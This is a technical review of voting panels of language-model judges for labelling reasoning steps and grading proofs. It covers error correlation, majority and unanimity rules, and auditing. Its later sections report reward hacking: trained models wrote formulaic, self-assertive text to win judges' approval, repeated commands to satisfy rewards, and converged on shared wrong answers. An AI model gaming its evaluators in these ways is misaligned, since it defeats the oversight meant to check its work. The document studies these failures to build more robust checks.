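The panel's lead over the PRMs was statistically significant on MATH-500. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, its lead over the larger PRM was within the margin of error. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so results on it are imprecise. The panel needs large models to generate several full solutions, whereas a PRM only has to score existing ones. Because the panel compares final answers, it doesn't show which steps are correct.

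The solvers' errors were far from independent. Models from different families had an average error correlation (φ) of 0.47, higher than in the nine-judge study, and four votes with that correlation amount to only 1.7 effective votes. The panel could still do well because φ measures whether models tend to be wrong on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

Voting can select the right free-form answer even when most models are wrong, because their wrong answers can differ. Suppose five models solve a problem whose answer is 84. If two answer 84 and the others answer 72, 80 and 96, the correct answer wins with two votes. This can't happen with yes-or-no verdicts, because all the judges who are wrong give the same verdict. If only two of five judges reject an incorrect step, the other three accept it and the wrong verdict wins.

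### The shared-error floor

Free-form answers still coincide sometimes. Liu calls the probability that the whole panel agrees on one wrong answer the *shared-error floor*, because no method based on agreement can detect such an error. In Liu's model, each problem has its own probability p that a model solves it. A model that fails gives one especially tempting wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a different wrong answer of its own. For M models,

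floor = s^M · E[(1 − p)^M],

where E is the average over problems. Liu assumes that p follows a beta distribution, with a mean equal to the models' average accuracy and a spread that reproduces their error correlation.

Suppose four models have an average accuracy of 50% and an error correlation of 0.47. The statistical model implies that all four fail on 26% of problems, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. If s is 0.5, all four agree on the tempting answer for 0.5⁴ × 26% ≈ 1.6% of problems. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the floor is the full 26%.

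Liu measured a floor of zero on two sets of AIME problems, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. The floor is not always near zero in mathematics, since it was 4.0% on OlympiadBench. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA. Some of the shared GPQA errors came from following a common convention, such as reporting a thermochemical quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

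The same model can show how correlated errors would affect a vote on steps. Suppose three judges have Claude Sonnet 4's error rates on Hard2Verify, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39 both among correct steps and among wrong ones. That value is only a guess borrowed from MNLI. With that correlation, the three judges would unanimously accept 33% of the wrong steps, compared with 18% if their errors were independent.

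| Rule | Precision, independent errors | Precision, φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 71% | 71% |
| Majority of three | 70% | 70% |
| Unanimity of three | 88% | 80% |

Under these assumptions, requiring unanimity would still raise precision, but by only about half as much as for independent judges.

Asking judges to name the first wrong step would not fully restore the advantage of free-form answers. Judges that wrongly flag a step may pick different ones, but judges that miss every error all answer that there is none. For some steps, each judge could instead work out the result before seeing the one given. Several models that divide 50 by 7 separately are unlikely to all get 7.3. But if a step is wrong because it leaves out a necessary argument, the judges have no result to compare.

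## What has voting done for step labels in practice?

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one judge has improved step labels in some experiments and made no difference in others. The most likely reason is that a majority vote helps only if the judge catches most wrong steps in a single run. Requiring unanimous acceptance has raised precision more reliably, but it rejects more correct work, and most of the evidence for it comes from whole proofs rather than individual steps.

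### Sixteen checks of every solution

Rahman and colleagues used voting to label steps without human labels or known answers. They took 8,000 mathematics problems, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and labelled the steps as follows:

1. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks each solution 16 times. Each check explains its verdict on every step and then states whether the answer is correct.
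2. For each step, the more common verdict among the 16 checks becomes the consensus.
3. The team picks one check at random from those that match the consensus on every step.
4. That check becomes a training example for a PRM.

A vote produces only labels, but some of the team's PRMs learn to write explanations, so the team needs a complete check. The consensus may not match any check, for instance if every check rejects a different step. This was probably rare, since about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions yielded an example.

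The team also labelled the same solutions in simpler ways and trained PRMs on each set of labels. The table gives the PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of the labels | PRM that gives only verdicts | PRM that also explains |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, which the model then criticises and revises | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| One check by a model that sees the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
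| Vote on the final verdict only | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on every step did best, beating even a checker that was given the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answer biases the checker towards accepting flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that don't. But voting only on the final verdict achieved 2.7 of the 3.6 points gained by the first PRM and 5.2 of the 5.9 gained by the second, so voting on individual steps added less than a point in each case.

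To measure the labels' accuracy directly, the team marked 788 steps in 75 solutions without seeing the automatic labels. Single checks agreed with the team on 76% of steps, and the vote agreed on 89%. This suggests that many of the checker's errors were random, and a majority vote removes such errors. With 16 votes, the majority nearly always matches the checker's more frequent verdict, so the checker was right more often than not on about 89% of the steps. Since single checks averaged only 76%, they must have been wrong on those same steps 15% to 21% of the time. The team did not report correct and wrong steps separately, so the figures do not show how many more wrong steps the vote caught.

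The labels improved by 13 percentage points, but the F1 scores of the PRMs rose by only 4 to 6 points. The two measures are not directly comparable, but training probably cancels some random errors by itself, because a PRM sees many similar steps, most of them labelled correctly.

Voting required about a million checks instead of 64,000, but it can partly make up for a smaller checker. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the checker, voting raised the F1 score from 61.8 to 65.1, above the 63.9 that the 32-billion-parameter model achieved with single checks.

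### Why voting did not help on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues tested whether many quick checks could replace one slow check. They had gpt-oss-20B check each Hard2Verify solution 32 times at its lowest reasoning effort. They then drew between 4 and 16 of these checks at random and took a majority vote on each step, repeating this ten times for each number of votes. The balanced F1 score from voting stayed close to 59.7, the score of a single quick check, whereas a single check at high effort scored 70.9. They suggest that checking steps is inherently sequential, so longer reasoning helps more than several quick checks.

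That may be true, but it does not explain why voting helped Rahman and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Hard2Verify is harder. If difficulty alone were responsible, voting should help less on the harder parts of ProcessBench, but it does not clearly do so. From the easiest part to the hardest, voted labels raised the F1 score of the PRM that explains its verdicts by 5.1, 7.3, 7.1 and 4.0 points. *GenPRM* (2025), which takes a majority vote among runs of a trained generative PRM, reports larger gains on harder problems, perhaps because they leave more room for improvement. However, Hard2Verify is harder than even the hardest part of ProcessBench, so these results do not rule out difficulty as an explanation.

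Rahman and colleagues voted to produce training data, while Pandit and colleagues voted to reach verdicts, but this does not seem to explain why their results differ. The comparison on 788 steps measured the labels before any training, and the vote was already much better. Voting has also improved verdicts directly. In *GenPRM*, a majority vote allowed a 7-billion-parameter PRM to outperform Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on ProcessBench. *R-PRM* (2025) combines several written analyses of a step into one verdict to reduce inconsistent reasoning and random variation.

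Over-acceptance explains the difference better. A balanced F1 of 59.7 implies that gpt-oss-20B caught only 43% to 45% of wrong steps at low effort, if it accepted between 90% and 97% of correct ones. When a judge catches fewer than half of wrong steps, a majority vote over independent checks catches even fewer. For example, if each check accepted 95% of correct steps and caught 43.5% of wrong ones, a majority vote of three would accept 99% of correct steps but catch only 40% of wrong ones, and the balanced F1 would fall to about 57. In practice some errors are easier to catch than others, which would make the fall smaller and could leave the score almost unchanged.

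The reported scores imply that, at high effort, gpt-oss-20B accepted about 93% of correct steps and caught 57% of wrong ones. If errors were independent, a majority vote among three such checks would raise the balanced F1 from 71 to about 75. Pandit and colleagues voted only among low-effort checks, so this prediction remains untested.

If the problem is that judges accept too much flawed work, a stricter voting rule should help even where majority voting does not. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting had almost no effect. They also tested a rule that rejects a proof if any check finds an error, using 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of olympiad proofs with human grades. The results improved steadily as the number of checks grew.

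*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found a similar pattern on 200 proofs from the same collection. Each judge saw a reference solution and graded every proof in several runs. The table compares three of those runs with two ways of combining them. Each figure is the share of pass-or-fail decisions that matched the human grade.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Unanimity of three runs |
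|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 84.2% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% |

Gpt-oss-120B and Gemma 4 tended to pass too many proofs, and they gained much more from unanimous voting than from majority voting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was stricter and did slightly better with majority voting. These verdicts were on whole proofs, not individual steps. A direct test for steps would apply the same judge and voting rules to both Hard2Verify and easier solutions.

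### Checking a proof in smaller and smaller parts

Repeating the same check gives a judge another chance to find an error, but does not make it examine the proof more closely. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a procedure in which the judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. The judge stops and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error, so obviously flawed proofs need few checks. With three rounds, a proof receives at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

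On 1,000 proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected (TNR) from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted (TPR) from 92% to 85%. As with GPT-5, some of the apparent false rejections were justified. The team read 20 of them, and 10 pointed to a critical error that the human graders had missed.

The team then used the procedure to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its own proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, the model scored 13 points out of 42 without checking, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with checks of progressively smaller parts. Checking smaller parts also used 25% fewer tokens than the repeated checks. Six problems are too few to establish how much better this method is, but the result suggests that varying what a judge looks at can be more useful than repeating the same check.

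### Varying the prompt

*AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used one judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with three different prompts. It varied the prompts by changing the worked example and adding an instruction to reread the material. The judge saw the correct answer and marked every step several times under each prompt, and the majority verdict became that prompt's vote. The label for a step was the average of the three votes, so it could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

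Tan and colleagues compared the average with a hard vote, which reduces the three votes to a single yes or no. On UniversalBench, a benchmark they built with human annotators, the hard vote was only slightly better than a single prompt, and averaging did better than the hard vote. They explain that the hard vote added little because the vote within each prompt had already removed most of the random variation.

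Averaging and the hard vote are more alike than this result suggests. The average of three yes-or-no votes is above one half exactly when at least two of them accept the step, so at that threshold the two methods always agree. Averaging can help only by preserving the difference between a 2–1 vote and a unanimous one. A developer can use that difference by setting a higher threshold, such as 0.9, which requires all three votes to accept the step. Tan and colleagues instead trained their PRM to reproduce the average, so it learned to score disputed steps lower than steps all three prompts accepted.

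The resulting PRM, Universal-PRM-7B, scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, slightly higher than a Qwen PRM of the same size (73.5). The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the two teams also used different solutions and labelling methods. On Hard2Verify, Universal-PRM-7B had the best balanced F1 of all the PRMs at marking every step, with 60.3 against 42.4 for the next best. But it did worse than both Qwen PRMs at locating the first error. This may be because it was trained on labels for every step in a trace, including those after the first error.

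### Agreement between different methods

Judges made by prompting one model in several ways still share that model's misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues instead combined two methods that judge a step differently. They prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge and derived hard labels from eight sampled continuations per step. They kept a solution for training only if both methods put the first error at the same step or neither found one.

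About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this *consensus filter*. The PRM trained on them was much better at locating errors than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. Without a PRM trained on a random 40% of the judge's labels for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this saving in training data came from the agreement between methods. The team later used the same filter on a larger data set to train the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs.

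A second labelling method can be more informative than a second similar judge because its mistakes have different causes. A judge may accept a false step because the argument sounds convincing. Labels from sampled continuations don't depend on how convincing the argument sounds, but they do depend on what happens later in the solution. PRMs trained on the two kinds of labels also failed differently. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95% of flawless solutions, while the one trained on continuation labels accepted 54%.

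The second method need not be as accurate as the first. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of wrong steps. A second judge of equal ability, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, leaves

0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 28%

of wrong steps with two acceptances. A different method that accepts 55% of wrong steps, but errs independently, leaves only 0.4 × 0.55 = 22%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a worse check can be the better addition.

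Agreement is also stronger evidence when both methods flag the same step than when both find no error. If both flag step 6 of a nine-step solution, they probably didn't agree by chance, since two mistaken flags could fall on many different steps. If both find no error, they may both have missed one. The PRMs trained on the two kinds of labels located only 22% and 12% of the errors on the hardest part of ProcessBench, so agreement that a solution has no error is weak evidence there. For example, both methods could miss the false quotient of 7.3 in the earlier solution about multiples of 7 if the judge did not redo the division.

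The filter also discards solutions on which the methods disagree. These probably include many with subtle errors, so the remaining training data may contain too few examples of the mistakes that are most important for a PRM to recognise.

### Votes among different models

*ARCHE* (2025) tests how well language models can extract an implicit chain of reasoning. Three different models judge each extracted inference that has a valid logical form, and the majority decides whether it is correct. The majority verdict agreed with human annotators more often than any of the three models did alone. This result is encouraging, but overall agreement does not show whether the vote caught more wrong inferences or only accepted more correct ones.

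Grayzel's study reports the two kinds of error separately for whole proofs. Gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B each graded all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, which cover 30 problems. The judges saw a reference solution and could give 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, with 6 or more counting as a pass. Human graders had passed 341 proofs.

| Judge or rule | Precision | TPR | Agreement with the human decision |
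|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 71.6% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 95.3% | 80.1% |
| Majority of the three | 74.4% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| Unanimity of the three | 85.5% | 77.7% | 87.9% |

Compared with the majority rule, unanimity raised precision by 11.1 percentage points and lowered TPR by 13.5 points. Overall agreement was about the same.

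Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity while analysing the data, then checked it on the 600 proofs not used to explore the data or select the judges. Before grading them, Grayzel predicted that unanimity would also have the highest overall agreement, but it tied with the majority rule at 87.3%. Unanimity again had higher precision than the majority rule (86.1% compared with 77.6%) and a lower TPR (78.3% compared with 92.3%). On ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs, unanimity raised precision by 10.1 points and lowered TPR by 23.4 points, a larger loss than the 14.0 points on the 600 proofs.

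A strict judge alone can provide much of the benefit of voting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a precision of 81.5% by itself, and requiring the other two judges to agree raised this by only four points. On the 600 held-out proofs, Gemma 4's vote made no difference, because it passed every proof that the other two both passed. On ProofBench, however, Gemma 4 was the most accurate of the three and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the least, so the best judge on one set of proofs may not be the best on another.

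The results also show how much the judges' errors overlapped. From the table, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 63 of the 659 proofs that the human graders had failed, gpt-oss-120B about 120 and Gemma 4 183. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed

659 × (63/659) × (120/659) × (183/659) ≈ 3

of these proofs. They actually passed 45. By the same calculation, the panel's precision would have been about 99% instead of 85.5%. The scoring scale explains part of the overlap, since 32 of the 45 proofs had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the judges could not give. A judge that considered such a proof mostly right had to round its score up to a pass or down to 1.

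The panel's main advantage over a leading model was its price. On a sample of 200 proofs, the majority vote agreed with the human decision as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did (85.5%) and cost $1.73 instead of $32.45. But gpt-oss-120B alone cost $0.32 and agreed 87.5% of the time in that run, with an average of 85.1% over four runs. Every judge in the study saw a reference solution, so these results may not carry over to step judges that work without one.

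### Checking the objections

To limit the false objections that build up over many checks, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, have a model check the objections too. Their verifier lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team labels new proofs as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
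2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the model makes m further assessments of whether the problem is real and justifies the score. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a problem that survives this check, the label is 1. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

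This scheme uses different voting rules for finding errors and for confirming them. Only a few analyses need to report an error for it to be considered, which suits a verifier that usually overlooks errors. A majority vote then decides whether the reported error is real. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming an error is easier than finding one, because the model only has to assess a stated problem instead of searching the whole proof.

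The team had noticed that a verifier rewarded only for the right score could give a flawed proof a low score for an invented reason. To prepare a model for the second task, they had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained the model to predict those grades. Adding the model's grade to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. However, the team measured that quality with the same model, so the improvement may be partly an artefact.

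The automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no error rates. The labels apply to whole proofs, although the analyses identify particular faults.

For the hardest problems, the team used a much stricter rule. The model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones using the objections. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 analyses. If a single analysis notices a particular error only 5% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will notice it with probability

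1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%.

The rule needs a very low rate of false objections. If each analysis wrongly objects to a correct proof 1% of the time, only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of correct proofs will pass, compared with 94% if the rate is 0.1%.

Experts graded the best proofs and found that the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and for the other problems it usually identified the real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that repeated checking can certify difficult proofs, but it does not show how much the voting contributed, because the result also depends on a specially trained verifier and a lot of computation.

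### Results and costs

The table brings the main experiments together. Their gains are on different measures and should not be compared directly.

| Study | What the votes were on | Rule | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Steps, 16 runs of one judge | Majority | Agreement with the team's labels rose from 76% to 89%, and PRM F1 from 63.9 to 67.5 | 16 times as many checks |
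| Pandit and colleagues | Steps, 4 to 16 quick runs of one judge | Majority | Almost none | 4 to 16 times as many checks |
| Tan and colleagues | Steps, three prompts to one judge | Average of the prompts' majority verdicts | Better labels than a hard vote | Several runs of each prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | Location of the first error, by a judge and by sampled continuations | Keep the solution only if both agree | Similar PRM accuracy with 40% of the data | 60% of solutions discarded |
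| *ARCHE* | Individual inferences, three models | Majority | Closer to human verdicts than any single model | Three models per inference |
| Huang and colleagues | Whole proofs and their parts, one judge | Reject if any check finds an error | TNR rose from 66% to 82% | TPR fell from 92% to 85%, with up to seven checks |
| Grayzel | Whole proofs, three models | Unanimity instead of majority | Precision rose by 11.1 points | TPR fell by 13.5 points |
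| Shao and colleagues | Whole proofs, many runs of one verifier | A few objections, each confirmed by a majority | Replaced human labels in the last two training rounds | Many checks per proof, with some proofs left unlabelled |

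## Does a panel hold up when a model is optimised against it?

A panel is harder to exploit than a single judge, but only where its members make different mistakes. Selection and training favour whatever the judges overrate together, and comparing the judges' scores can't reveal these shared errors, so finding them requires evidence from outside the panel, such as expert labels or exact checks. Most of the experiments below use judges that score whole answers, so they are indirect evidence about step judges.

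### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend the model in which a score is true quality plus error. They split judge j's score for a candidate solution into three parts:

score_j = q + b_j + e_j.

Here q is the true quality, b_j is the amount by which the judge overrates every candidate for that problem, and e_j is an error that varies between candidates. Since b_j raises all candidates' scores equally, only e_j, of the two errors, can affect which candidate wins.

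Suppose a panel averages J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's error is then

v = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J),

which is σ² divided by the effective number of votes.

If a developer keeps the candidate with the highest panel score out of K, the panel overrates that winner by an average of at most

√(2v ln K),

leaving aside the constant b. The table gives this bound for judges with an error variance of 1.

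| Panel | Variance of the panel's error | Bound for K = 16 | Bound for K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Five judges, independent errors | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.94 | 2.75 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 2.58 |

A correlation of 0.6 removes about two thirds of the benefit of having five judges, and searching over more candidates can cancel the rest. With 59 candidates, the bound for the five correlated judges is as high as the bound for one judge with 16 candidates. Five independent judges would reach that level only with about a million candidates.

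These figures are upper limits. For one judge with normally distributed errors and 16 equally good candidates, the bound is 2.35, but the expected overrating is 1.77. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, which a severe shared blind spot could violate. During training, the model changes in response to the scores, so the bound holds only if the panel's errors still average zero, and are still as rarely extreme, on the model's new outputs. That condition fails if the model learns to write steps the judges overrate.

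### Why agreement cannot certify a panel

A developer might hope to notice trouble when the judges start to disagree. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. If the judges share the same constant b, its expected value is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For the five judges in the table, the disagreement is 0.80 when their errors are independent and 0.32 when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The correlated panel disagrees less, but its average score has more than three times the error variance.

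A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the judges agree because they are accurate or because they share a mistake. Suppose five judges all give a step about 0.9. The step may deserve that score, or it may deserve 0.3 because it contains a false theorem that all five score as correct. The proof generalises this example. Take any pattern of shared error that averages zero over the candidates, add it to the true quality of each candidate and subtract it from every judge's error. The scores stay the same, and so does every statistic computed from them. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs an external anchor or an assumption about how the errors arise.

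If the reference that a developer measures judges against has independent errors of its own, those errors look like an error that all the judges share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the panel's error was 0.625, but a noisy reference raised the estimate to as much as 1.626. Measuring the judges against two references and keeping only the part of their apparent errors common to both comparisons brought the estimate back to 0.623. This works only if the two references make independent mistakes, which is more plausible for a program and a judge than for two similar language models.

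### Tests with real reward models

As Afrin and Shihab recount, Coste and colleagues (2024) showed that combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, could greatly reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles held up better when their members differed from pretraining onwards, and not only in fine-tuning. Even then, every member made some of the same errors.

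In their main test, Afrin and Shihab had a very small model write up to 32 solutions to each of 320 grade-school problems. Five reward models scored the solutions, and a program checked the answers. On the 120 problems set aside for testing, choosing the solution with the highest average score across all five models gave a correct solution 10.0% of the time. That was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for a single reward model, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores, or by any form of weighting, did not clearly beat the plain average.

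Another test measured quality with a separate reward model. Going from one judge to four reduced the overrating of the winning solution by 33% for one writing model and 46% for another, but the quality gap between that solution and the best available candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%. The larger panel therefore gave more realistic scores without choosing much better solutions. Its four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

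These results come from small reward models and weak writers, and the main test used a model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt. Afrin and Shihab also calculated a guaranteed limit on the panel's error from 80 pairs of solutions, but it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Training against a panel

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) directly tested whether a panel holds up when a model is trained against it. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, was trained on grade-school mathematics without using the known answers. After each solution, a judge was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first, the model acted as its own judge. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when trained with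 the known answers.

When training continued well beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic. Some included the claim that "the only logical conclusion" was that the answer was right, and others repeated the result many times. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to the judge's tendency to agree with confident statements.

Averaging the rewards from four judges (the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the same late collapse. The model had found templates that most of the judges endorsed.

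This result is more discouraging because the panel collapsed even though its averaging rule gave a lot of weight to a single confident objection. The rule averages the logarithms of the judges' probabilities. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the result is equivalent to a probability of 0.29, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.68. However, all four judges were fairly small, and one of them was the model being trained, so a panel of strong outside judges might hold up longer.

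A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) suggests that adding more judges of the same kind would not have solved the problem. As an ensemble grows, the result of training on it approaches the result of training on its members' long-run average reward. If the members share a bias, the model learns that bias.

Giving one judge some of the correct answers helped far more than using four judges without any. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithmic reward may be part of the reason, because a judge that has the correct answer can give "Yes" a tiny probability when the model's answer is wrong, which results in a very large penalty.

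### When a model votes on its own answers

Some training methods take a vote among the model's own solutions instead of using outside judges. The most common answer counts as correct, and solutions that reach it earn a reward. Rahman and colleagues tried this as a comparison, using 16 solutions per problem. At first, accuracy was similar to that from training on the known answers. After 150 training steps it collapsed, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer in all 16 solutions.

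Suppose the answer to a problem is 84, but six of the 16 solutions give 72, five give 84 and the other five each give a different answer. The six solutions with 72, the most common answer, earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Under GRPO, solutions with 72 then have an advantage of 1.29 and those with 84 have an advantage of −0.77. The next round will probably contain more 72s. Once all 16 solutions agree, the model stops learning from the problem.

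*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) observed this process on AIME 2024 problems, where agreement among the solutions rose much faster than in training on the known answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

*TRUER* (2026) explains the early success by pointing out that even when the majority is wrong, other wrong answers still correctly earn nothing. If three of 16 solutions share the winning wrong answer, one is correct and the other 12 are wrong in different ways, then 12 of the 16 rewards are right. This protection disappears as the model's answers become more alike. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and gives more weight to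 answers that an external tool confirms.

A panel of fixed outside judges does not have this particular weakness. Training changes the solutions but not the judges, so the model cannot raise its reward just by agreeing with itself and has to produce text that the judges accept. The PRM that Rahman and colleagues trained on voted labels also avoided this weakness, because it stayed fixed while the model learned. The panel tested by Rentschler and Roberts was only partly fixed, since one of its four judges changed along with the model.

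### Exact checks with a veto

Known answers, executed code and proof checkers can catch errors that every language model on a panel shares, because persuasive wording doesn't affect these checks. But each covers only part of what a step judge should measure. An answer check misses a false step that leads to the right answer. A proof checker tests only the formal statement it receives, so it misses mistakes in translating the step from ordinary language.

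Programs can also check for known tricks, even where they cannot decide whether a step is correct. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix software, with a reward that depended partly on a language model's verdict on each stage of the work. An agent could satisfy a requirement to keep retrying a repair by running the same test several times. The team therefore added programs that look for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar behaviour. A violation lowers the reward, but passing the check adds nothing to it.

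After 30 training steps with these penalties, the model solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, compared with 49.4% without them. The model trained without the penalties repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, while the one trained with them hardly did so at all. Even without the penalties, the model improved on its starting score of 44.0%, so the judge's reward was useful despite the exploitation.

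*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar principle for agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions. A language model reviews each proposed change, but a program can reject the change whatever the reviewer decides. Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, including six that the reviewer had approved and that then made the agent worse. One of those six lowered the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the drop was found only by rerunning the tests. In some test sets, a language model also helped decide which outputs passed, so this check was not fully independent of a model's judgement.

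Fixed checks miss any trick their designers did not anticipate, and they can enforce a mistake in the reference labels. In one of Wahi's cases, a data-processing bug had labelled a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The optimiser treated the agent's correct objection as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

### A judge kept out of training

A judge that isn't used for the reward can catch tricks that work only on the training judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with one judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers, but only for evaluation.

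Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The measure understates the problem because it counts an acceptance as wrong only if all three outside judges reject it.

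The weak judge made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges marked criteria as met when an answer met them only in part, credited answers with claims they didn't state, and mistook a related idea for the required one. Outside judges may therefore make some of the same mistakes as the training judge. They can also apply the same flawed criteria. When the stronger judge was used for training, judges given the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

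Outside judges can give conflicting results. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as references, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. Liu and colleagues found, with invented policies, that a trick a model learns from one judge can also work on another judge that wasn't used in training.

### Escalation to experts

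A developer can ask experts to review the steps on which the judges disagree. The experts can then correct errors that only some of the judges make, but they won't see errors that all the judges make, because those steps pass unanimously.

In the earlier example of three judges that had Claude Sonnet 4's error rates and made correlated errors, a fifth of the unanimously accepted steps were wrong. Experts who looked only at split votes would find none of these errors, so they should also check a random sample of unanimously accepted steps.

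Disagreement may not even be a good way to choose training data. In a small experiment, Afrin and Shihab compared models trained on requests that caused high disagreement with models trained on random requests. Over three pairs of runs, the difference in quality averaged 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069), which is too imprecise to show a benefit or rule one out.

### Auditing a panel

The methods and results of these studies suggest the following procedure for auditing a panel of step judges, though none of them provides a complete audit. The first five steps come before the panel is in use.

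1. **Collect and label traces.** Use several traces per problem from the model that the developer will optimise, on problems of the intended difficulty. Experts mark every step without seeing the judges' verdicts. A second expert marks some of the traces independently, which gives an estimate of the errors in the labels.
2. **Count shared errors directly.** Measure TPR and TNR for each judge and for the panel's rule. Then count the wrong steps that every judge accepts. Correlations between pairs of judges do not determine this number, as Afrin and Shihab note.
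3. **Calculate a range for precision.** Suppose the panel accepts 90% of correct steps and 20 of 100 wrong ones. The 95% interval for the second rate is roughly 12% to 28%. If 58% of steps are correct, the panel's precision is then between about 82% and 91%. The true range is wider, because wrong steps in the same trace are often related.
4. **Test the winners.** Let the panel choose among as many candidates as it will face in use, and have experts mark the steps of the chosen traces. If precision is clearly lower there than in randomly chosen traces, selection is already favouring the panel's errors.
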